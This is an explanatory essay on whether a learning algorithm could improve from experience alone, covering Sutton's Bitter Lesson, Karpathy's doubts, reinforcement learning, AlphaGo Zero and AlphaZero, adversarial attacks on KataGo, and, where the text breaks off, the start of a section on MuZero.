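# Does a single "turn the crank" algorithm exist that learns from experience alone?

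## The question, and what people still supply to learning machines

A "turn the crank" algorithm is a hypothetical learning program that people could start once and leave to improve through its own contact with the world, without preparing its data or steering its training. This use of the expression comes from Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher who helped found OpenAI. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay of 1 October, Karpathy (2025) wrote that the field had no such algorithm and asked, "Does such an algorithm even exist?"

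Karpathy explained why language models, the programs behind chatbots, do not learn from experience alone. They first learn to predict an enormous quantity of human-written text. People then write or select a smaller set of examples for the models to learn from. In the last stage the models practise and receive rewards, but engineers tune the mixture of tasks.

People who think an algorithm could learn from experience alone usually offer two "example proofs". One is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. The other is animals, since a squirrel learns its way around without a training set. Karpathy thought Go was too simple and closed to represent the real world. He also thought a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes must have been born with most of that skill. He held these views tentatively. He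 still considered learning from experience alone an ideal worth pursuing, though perhaps one that nobody will reach in practice, and he attached "double digit percent uncertainty" to that judgement.

### Turing's child and Sutton's lesson

The ambition is much older than language models. In 1947, Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a machine ought to be able to learn from experience (FutureLearn, *Alan Turing and imitation*). He estimated that writing an adult mind by hand might take sixty programmers fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. In the best-known form of the idea, he instead proposed to write a program for a child's mind and educate it (Turing, 1950). He hoped that the program would be short because a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

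Turing's child machine still needs a lot of help from people. He traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, and education requires a teacher. He also did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution: the structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than nature, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Researchers now call a slow search of this kind an outer loop. In Turing's proposal a person runs this loop, and each pass produces a learner that then learns within one lifetime or one training run.

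Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, made the most influential modern argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded through search and self-play, in which a system learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helped each time in the short run but later held progress back, because computation kept getting cheaper and only search and learning could use arbitrary amounts of it. He concluded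 that researchers should build in only "the meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and leave out what people have already discovered about it.

In each comparison in this history, the winner contained less human knowledge than its rival, but none contained zero. In Sutton's own example from computer vision, the networks that replaced hand-designed edge detectors kept convolution, a design that applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton's essay came out. According to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), he counted convolutional networks among the products of human ingenuity that Sutton's account leaves out. The trend is good evidence for favouring less built-in knowledge, but weak evidence that learning machines will eventually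 need none. Sutton has since described the lesson as an observation about one period, which need not hold for the next seventy years.

He made that remark in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, which prompted Karpathy's essay. Builders of language models like to cite *The Bitter Lesson* in their own support because their systems improve with more computation. A heading on Patel's page states that these models do not follow the lesson. Sutton's spoken answer was more divided. He said that language models exploit massive computation and are in some ways a classic case of the lesson, but that they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and the supply of that knowledge ends with the Internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach.

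Sutton was much firmer about what these models lack. They learn what a person did in a given situation, whereas a learner in his sense acts, sees what happens and changes accordingly. As a compromise, Patel suggested that imitation could serve as a prior, meaning whatever a learner brings to its first experience, since a model that already gets some answers right gives rewards something to reinforce. Sutton disagreed. He said that a prior is a first guess about some truth, and that a system that only imitates has no goal and therefore no truth against which to check the guess. He added that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck with it, though he called his psychological explanation for this speculation. The two men came closer to agreeing that a new employee becomes useful by picking up how the company works and what its clients like, and that nobody could have taught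 all of this beforehand. Sutton said the world is too big for everything about it to be built in in advance, so a capable agent needs continual learning, which goes on throughout use with no separate training phase.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, shares this conviction. He told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does not answer how it can learn for itself, Physics World reported. Sequoia Capital, an investor in his new company, describes it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as trying to build a machine that learns for itself, without human data.

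### How a machine learns from reward

Sutton and Silver have in mind reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. The system learns from experience, which is the stream of observations, actions and rewards it gets from its own interaction with its surroundings.

Suppose a small robot lives in a corridor of five squares, with a charger on square five. It can sense the number of its square and roll left or right. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger and 0 at every other step. The rule that sets these rewards is called the reward function. Nobody tells the robot to roll right. At first its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, picks left or right with equal probability, so it reaches the charger by luck.

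Two further components let it do better. A value function predicts how much reward will follow from each square. Designers usually make distant rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the robot always rolls right, square four is worth 1, square three 0.9, square two 0.81 and square one about 0.73. A world model predicts what happens next if the robot takes a given action. For example, it predicts that rolling right from square two leads to square three. Sutton also lists perception, which constructs the learner's sense of where it is. In the corridor, the builder has already done this by numbering the squares.

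The robot has to discover those values. It could wait until the end of each trip and see how things turned out, but temporal-difference learning lets it start sooner, by correcting each prediction with the help of the next one. Sutton gave the first formal results on such methods in 1988, and he stressed that prediction needs no teacher, because the training examples come from the ordinary sequence of sensory input. The simplest version of the rule is

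V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

where V(S) is the predicted value of the situation the learner has just left, S′ is the situation in which it now finds itself, R is the reward it received on the way, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It measures how far the old prediction lay from a slightly better-informed one.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter in the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office at six and expects to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the commuter reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and now expects the drive to take another 35 minutes. The quantity to predict is time, so R is the 5 minutes already gone, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. With α set at ½, the prediction for "leaving the office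 on a Friday" rises from 30 to 35 minutes while the commuter is still in the car park. The trip takes 43 minutes. A commuter who learned only from the final outcome would have had to wait until reaching home to find an error of 13 minutes and revise the estimate to 36.5.

The same arithmetic spreads value backwards along the corridor from the charger. Suppose all values start at 0 and α is again ½. The first time the robot reaches the charger from square four, the error is 1, so the value of square four becomes 0.5. The next time the robot rolls from square three to square four, it receives no reward, but square four now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of square three rises to 0.225. After enough trips, even square one has a value above 0, although the robot has never received a reward there.

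Patel asked about founding a company, where the payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton thought the same principle applied: progress raises the founder's expectation of success, and that rise acts as a reward for the step that caused it. Karpathy was not convinced and suspected that people do something other than reinforcement learning. The robot in the corridor passes square four again within seconds, but a founder hardly ever meets the same situation twice, so what the founder learned in one situation has to carry over to others that resemble it. Researchers call this generalisation, and Sutton conceded to Patel that no current method is good at producing it. When a system does generalise well, he said, "The researchers did it", by trying one representation after another until something worked.

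A related worry, which Turing raised in 1950, is that rewards carry too little information. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. Karpathy makes a modern version of this argument, saying that networks with billions of adjustable numbers need a rich signal to set them. Sutton replies that reward was never meant to be the only source of learning. The learner also trains its world model on everything it senses, and reward is a small, though crucial, part of that. This answers Turing's objection without bringing back the teacher, but it leaves open how many years of sensing and acting the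 learner would need before its world model was any good.

### What the phrase asks for

Karpathy wanted a single, clean algorithm that would learn "automatically from experience alone". A system can meet some of these demands without meeting all of them.

A single algorithm might be one procedure that engineers run afresh for every task, or one learner that encounters all its tasks in one lifetime. Patel raised a point from the philosopher Toby Ord that MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, was a general method for producing specialists, because each game required its own training run. Sutton answered that MuZero's makers had not been trying to build one agent for all games. He sees a person as living in one world, where chess is one of the situations that come up. Success with the first kind of algorithm is therefore only partial evidence for the second.

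Algorithms can be more or less clean. A single program with a thousand separate routines for a thousand jobs is not clean. Turing's notebook is closer to a clean algorithm, and so is a program that follows Sutton's advice to stop designing special ways for machines to think about space, objects or other agents.

Learning is automatic only if no engineer restarts a failed run, changes a setting halfway or chooses what the system practises next. Machine learning has seldom worked like that. Brooks observed in another essay that AI programs do not wander around the world ready to learn about whatever they find. He saw that engineers had analysed the problem for each successful application, selected algorithms and connected them by hand, sometimes after months of collecting the right data.

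"From experience alone" is the hardest part of the question to define. It plainly excludes a stock of correct answers that people have prepared, but it allows learning in the company of others. Karpathy and Sutton agree that an animal may watch another animal do something, but that nobody feeds the right action into its muscles as a target to copy. The nearest exception Karpathy could think of was an adult guiding a child's hand with a spoon, and he was not sure that the brain trains on the movement even then. Sutton had more trouble with school, and eventually set it aside as a special case, found in people but not in nature generally. The distinction between learning from experience and learning from prepared data can be small. A machine that chooses to open a book and tries to guess the next word is also predicting what it will observe. It differs from a language model mainly because it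 chose to read the book and could act on what it read.

Whether "such an algorithm exists" can also mean three different things: that one is possible in principle, that somebody could write it down, or that it could learn with the resources available to us. An algorithm can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Imagine a program that tries every possible robot controller up to 1,000 bits long, runs each for a day in an identical copy of the world, and keeps the one that collects the most reward. A student could write it in an afternoon, and it would find the best controller of that size for that world. But it would have to try more than 10^301 controllers, and the universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old. Squirrels evidently learn with modest resources, since they run on the energy in their food, but nobody knows how to write down an algorithm that learns as they do. Karpathy's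 doubts about animals are relevant here, because the resources needed for a squirrel's learning may include the evolution that produced it. "We are not going to re-run evolution", he wrote, and he regards pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict human text, as a crude replacement for it.

### What a learner has before it learns

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a compact way of keeping the accounts. He wrote

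cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. "Innate" covers machines here, and means present before any learning. For the corridor robot, a is the temporal-difference rule, r is the numbering of the squares, k would be a map if somebody had installed one, and e is all the rolling back and forth. A true blank slate sets r and k to zero and cuts a down to some minimal operation, such as adjusting the network's connections in response to reward. Marcus finds this view in John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper, and something close to it in Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with whom he debated the matter in 2017.

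No working system can learn from experience alone. Marcus cites David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem to show that a is never zero. Suppose a learner has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess what comes next. Among all conceivable worlds that begin this way, as many continue with a 1 as with a 0, so every method of guessing is right half the time on average. A learner beats chance only if it favours some continuations before it has any evidence for them, and if that preference happens to suit the world it is in. Marcus uses 1992 work by Stuart Geman and colleagues to conclude that r is never zero either.

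So nothing could learn from experience alone in the literal sense. But the theorem doesn't settle Karpathy's question, because it gives equal weight to all conceivable worlds, while a turn-the-crank algorithm has to succeed only in ours, whose regularities are not a random draw. A short, general set of built-in assumptions that suits this world might be enough. Marcus doubts this and expects different kinds of task to need different innate machinery, but he grants that nobody has searched systematically for what helps across many kinds of problem.

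He also rejects the popular reply that evolution is another form of learning, so that whatever an animal inherits counts as experience too. On that usage, he says, one might as well count rock formations as products of learning. For an engineer he is surely right, since the new label does not make the inherited part any easier to obtain. But the older argument from possibility still holds, because natural selection produced learners without an engineer. That shows an outer loop can run without people, which is a weaker claim than that one lifetime of experience is enough.

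Marcus's formula has no units and says nothing about the shape of f, so it cannot measure how blank a slate is. Its variable e also hides a good deal of human work. Somebody may have built the world in which the experience takes place, written the reward, or picked out the examples. And the formula has no place for the engineer who watches the training run and steps in. If one keeps a, r and k together and unpacks the rest, there are five outside inputs to look for in any system that people offer as an example:

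- the environment: who built the world in which the learner acts, what it can sense and do there, and whether it may start again after a failure;
- the reward: who wrote the rule that scores events, and how often it pays out;
- built-in structure and knowledge, which takes in everything from the learning rule and the layout of the network to the rules of a game;
- prepared data, such as text, labels or demonstrations that people produced or selected;
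- tuning or intervention during training, including settings that somebody changed after a bad run, the order of the lessons, and the decision to stop.

In animals, evolution provides the built-in structure and much of the reward that an engineer provides for a learning machine. For example, animals evolved to find hunger unpleasant.

A defender of the clean algorithm can fairly object that these inputs should not all count against it equally. An environment and a reward set the problem, and any learner needs both. Sutton says openly that the reward function is arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. The other three inputs help to solve the problem, which the algorithm was supposed to do by itself. That distinction holds only as long as the reward doesn't include part of the solution. If the builder of the corridor gives the robot a tenth of a point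 for each roll to the right, the builder has found the way to the charger and written it into the reward. Sutton would like part of the reward to come from the learner's growing understanding of its surroundings. A person would still have to write that rule, but perhaps only once for all the learner's tasks.

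## AlphaZero: learning Go by self-play

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a square grid. Each player tries to surround more territory than the other, and captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rules fit on a page, but before DeepMind began working on Go, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

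DeepMind's first successful Go programs learned to predict expert moves from human games, then improved by playing against themselves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play. Within months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). People who cite "AlphaZero" as proof that a machine can learn from experience alone usually mean both programs, and most of the detailed evidence about Go comes from AlphaGo Zero.

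### How the program learns

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The network's predictions direct the search, and the network then learns from the results of the search.

The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, which start at random values. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, so it is a policy. The output v is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, so it is a value function.

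Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations. In AlphaGo Zero's training, each search ran 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the program instead scores the position exactly by the rules.

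At each step, a simulation follows the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum is the total number of tries for all moves from the position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rated as likely but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

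Suppose there are three candidate moves, c is 1, and the search has made 100 tries so far:

| Move | Network's probability P | Tries N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

The search tries C next, although C's only earlier try turned out badly. If this simulation reaches a position worth +0.60 to the player choosing, C's average rises to +0.20 and the search picks C again. If the position is worth −0.40 instead, C's average drops to −0.30 and its total to about 0.035, so the search goes back to A.

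If after 1,600 simulations A has 400 tries, B has 200 and C has 1,000, the search gives the three moves probabilities of 25%, 12.5% and 62.5%. These probabilities, written π, are usually much better than the network's own, which in this example are 60%, 30% and 10%. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random with the search's probabilities, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the move with the most tries. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search to give every legal move some chance of being tried.

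The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game. If the network had rated the position at 0.10 and the player won, this term would be 0.81. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example it is 1.72, and it would drop to its minimum of 0.90 if the two sets matched. The last term keeps the network's numbers small, a common precaution against memorising the examples.

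A network trained on the results of one search gives the next search better starting guesses, so the games improve and so do the training examples. At first the network's value estimates are noise, but every game has a winner, and the network can begin to learn from that. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far generated games in batches of 25,000, and a newly trained version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game test. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

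### What the matches measured

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other 100 times, under the same two-hour time limits as Lee Sedol's match. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games using 4 of Google's machine-learning chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

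This score does not measure how much the program gained by ignoring human games, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues tested network design separately by training four designs on the same self-play games. A residual network, a newer type taken from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Combining the policy and the value in one network added about another 600. DeepMind (2017) attributed the gain in power and efficiency mainly to the change of algorithm, but these tests show that better network design also contributed a great deal.

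In a second comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught network became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training.

That result shows that self-play beats imitation alone. It doesn't show whether human games are a bad starting point for self-play, because the human-trained copy never went on to play itself. The closest test is a match against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after a longer training run, with a larger network, of 40 days and 29 million games. Master also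 used handcrafted features of the board, so human games may not have been the only reason it lost.

Sutton still has good reason to see the result as vindication. It fits the pattern of *The Bitter Lesson*, and in Karpathy's summary of Sutton's view, language models are like AlphaGo, which began with human games and lost to AlphaZero. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote a commentary accompanying the AlphaGo Zero paper, also concluded that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise.

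AlphaGo Zero's games also looked like the product of learning. After three hours, it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups can survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It learned about ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although people learn about them in their first lessons.

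AlphaZero then showed that the method also worked for chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and almost the same settings for all three games, though they trained a separate network for each. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. At Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

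### Was it a blank slate?

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus objected that none of the terms in his formula for what is built in was zero. The program did not discover by reinforcement its tree search algorithm or the representation that came with it, in which the game is a branching structure of moves and replies. Convolution, the rules and the layout of the board were also built in. The AlphaGo Zero paper itself lists the rules, the grid structure and the symmetries of the board as knowledge that someone would have to replace for another game.

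Marcus's best evidence is a comparison with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games. That program received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. Marcus assumed that it could not have mastered Go without changes, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed some of its strength to the additional structure. In his view, AlphaGo Zero demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and left the failure unpublished, but he offered no evidence for this.

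He is right that "blank slate" was an overstatement, but only some of the built-in structure was essential.

Go's symmetries were helpful but not necessary for learning the game. A Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and also rotated or reflected positions at random during its searches. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use them even in Go. It still became slightly stronger than the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but it played 21 million training games of Go, over four times as many, so more experience may have made up for the missing knowledge.

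Convolution suits Go well because the rules are the same across the board and captures depend on neighbouring points. AlphaZero also succeeded at chess, which convolution suits less well because a queen can cross the board in one move. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if DeepMind could match its results in similar training time without convolution or something that served the same purpose. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) has since described a professional-level Go program trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on convolution in the same way. A program therefore doesn't need convolution to play Go well, but this doesn't prove Marcus wrong about training time, and a transformer has a built-in structure of its own.

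The case for tree search is much stronger. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability. During training, the search also supplied the improved probabilities that the network learned to copy. Silver and colleagues mention two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned Go from self-play by temporal-difference learning. Both reached only a weak amateur level, even though NeuroGo's designers had built much Go knowledge into its network. Those programs also ran on much weaker computers, so the difference isn't all due to search. But these results give little reason to think that self-play and reward would have been enough without search.

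Sutton can accept most of this, since *The Bitter Lesson* favours search. He and Marcus disagree about how widely one set of built-in methods will apply. Marcus thinks tree search suits board games, but that a game like Diplomacy, where players form alliances, requires some understanding of other minds. He points out that AlphaZero could not play on a board of a different size without retraining, while a person could do so at once.

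To look ahead, the tree search also needed to know exactly what position each move would produce. AlphaZero got this from rules that people had programmed, which gave it a perfect world model. MuZero later learned its own model for looking ahead, so the exact rules turned out to be unnecessary for board games. They still helped AlphaZero a great deal, because errors in its 800 simulations per training move could come only from the network's evaluations.

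Built-in knowledge can also reduce the computation needed for learning. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, learns from self-play like AlphaZero but also has handcrafted inputs, including one that marks stones that a ladder can capture. The machine-learning researcher Eric Jang told Patel that Wu had cut the computation needed for a very strong program by a factor of 40. Jang added that, with the help of AI coding tools, a project that once took a team of DeepMind researchers and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. Some of the reduction in computation came from Wu's general improvements to training, so it doesn't show that knowledge of Go alone provides a 40-fold reduction. But KataGo has information about ladders from its first game, while AlphaGo Zero had to spend much of its training learning about them.

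### A closed game

Karpathy objects that Go is too simple and closed to stand for the real world. He says that, for an algorithm, Go is "a harder version of tic tac toe". This objection would apply even if AlphaZero had started completely blank.

The comparison understates how hard Go is. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board with noughts, crosses and blanks, and a computer can check all of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Go has about 10^172 possible positions. AlphaGo Zero's rules ended each game after at most 722 moves, so its 4.9 million games contained at most about 3.5 billion positions. The program had to evaluate nearly every position in a new game by its resemblance to earlier ones, and playing well that way was an achievement in generalisation.

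The comparison does, however, accurately describe what kind of problem Go is. In both games, each player sees the whole board and chooses from a fixed set of moves. Chance plays no part, the rules never change, and the winner can be determined with certainty. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden.

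Such games are also unusually good for learning from experience because they allow self-play. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of matching strength, which matters a great deal at the beginning. If a random player practised only against Lee Sedol, it would lose every game and receive a reward of −1 each time, so it could not learn which moves were less bad. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they trained a new program against KataGo, and they had to start it against early, weaker versions and move it to stronger ones as it improved. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so nobody has to plan this progression.

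Few tasks outside games get harder as the learner improves. Shirts, for example, don't become harder to fold as a robot gets better at folding them. A person can arrange a sequence of increasingly hard tasks, but self-play did this automatically. Researchers have also tried to get language models to set problems for one another, which adds the difficulty of checking the answers.

Go programs can easily check the result of a game. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a definite result for any position. The scoring people normally use assumes that players have settled the boundaries of their territory before they count, and a program that moves at random may stop long before then. So engineers had to set up suitable scoring, but only once. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging whether a doctor handled a difficult conversation well, or whether a new company is on the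 right track.

AlphaGo Zero could also practice quickly and safely. Its first run averaged about 19 games a second, and a person who played one game a day would need over 13,000 years to play as many. If a typical game lasted 200 moves, the program also searched more than a trillion imagined continuations. No game harmed anyone, and each one began from an empty board. By contrast, a robot that falls down the stairs may break, and a founder can't restart a company from its first day to try another plan.

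AlphaZero is still relevant to Karpathy's question despite these advantages. It shows that a simple loop can go from random behaviour to superhuman skill without human examples, which many people doubted for a problem as large as Go. But the loop received exact feedback on an enormous number of attempts, so its success is weak evidence that a learner could do the same with a few ambiguous attempts in a world it cannot restart.

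### The attacks on KataGo

Even in Go, where a program can generate its own practice games, self-play leaves surprising gaps in the program's play. Wang and colleagues found such gaps by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could run KataGo's network during its own searches to predict KataGo's replies.

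The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early, so that the game ended with the adversary ahead under Tromp–Taylor rules. One could dismiss this as a technicality of computer scoring, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary.

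The new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the threat until the ring can no longer be saved. The adversary won all 1,048 test games when the modified KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, the original KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer.

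The adversary is a poor Go player that most amateurs can beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Many researchers had expected self-play to prevent this. Under idealised conditions, some forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and in practice a program should find and fix its obvious weaknesses by playing against itself. Others had argued that such cycles disappear among highly skilled players of games like Go.

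KataGo's handcrafted additions do not cause the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues describe parallel work by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move. The ring attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reported the same misjudgement in four independently trained AlphaZero-style programs.

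Tseng and colleagues then examined three ways to repair the weakness. Wu had already begun the first. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions that showed the ring attack. KataGo learned to resist the original adversary, but retrained adversaries still beat it. One won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024 that ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input that marked such forbidden moves.

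For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that adversary. Each new KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the latest attack. They then trained a new adversary against the final KataGo, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into that program. The new adversary used another variant of the ring and won 81% of its games at 512 simulations per move.

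For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. This should have helped if convolution had caused the weakness by making the program focus too much on local patterns, but the new program was also vulnerable to ring attacks. They concluded that self-play was a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both players misjudge in the same way. They had not tested this explanation directly.

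The same explanation fits a famous Go problem, the 120th in the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. The problem contains very unusual shapes and depends on choices whose effects may appear a hundred moves later. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that, as far as the KataGo project knew, earlier programs almost completely failed on it. Similar positions had seldom come up in those programs' self-play games.

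A defender of learning from experience could fairly point out that the adversary was itself a learning program, so experience did find the flaw once it included a different kind of opponent. This suggests that a learner needs more varied experience than copies of itself can provide. The defender could also object that the attacked copies of KataGo were frozen, while Sutton wants agents that keep learning and would presumably stop repeating a losing move. This objection is weaker, because in the arms race the program did keep learning from its defeats, and after nine rounds a new form of the same trick could still beat it. People see through all these variants about equally easily once they understand the idea, but KataGo didn't learn the general lesson despite having far more practice with rings than any person.

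### What people supplied

- The environment: programmers wrote an exact simulator of Go, which lists the legal moves, calculates the result of each one and starts again on demand. Self-play supplied the opponent.
- The reward: people chose +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, paid once at the end of the game, and a scoring system that works for any final position. AlphaZero added 0 for a draw.
- Built-in structure and knowledge: designers provided the tree search, the network and its learning rule, and the rotations and reflections in AlphaGo Zero. They also decided how to encode each game. AlphaZero's input for Go had 17 layers, which showed the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. Its input for chess had 119, including layers for castling rights and repeated positions.
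- Prepared data: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used none. KataGo's developer later added the handmade positions against the ring attack.
- Tuning or intervention during training: Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo Zero's training ran without human intervention. Before the main run, however, they had used an automatic method to select the search settings, with a network from a preliminary run, and they repeated this before the 40-day run. AlphaZero kept these settings for all three games, except that the amount of exploration noise depended on the typical number of legal moves. People also fixed in advance when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, would drop.

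## MuZero, DreamerV3 and DiscoRL: general methods in simulated worlds

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game, settings that suited board games, and a learning rule they had written. Researchers at DeepMind have since built three systems that each do without one of these. MuZero plans ahead without being given the rules, DreamerV3 learns many kinds of task with the same settings, and DiscoRL uses a learning rule that a computer discovered. All three learned in games and other simulations that people had built.

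### MuZero: looking ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules for the legal moves in each position, for the position that each move produces, and for the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a neural network made of three functions:

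s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers s⁰ called the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f produces a policy p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, without predicting what the board or screen would look like.

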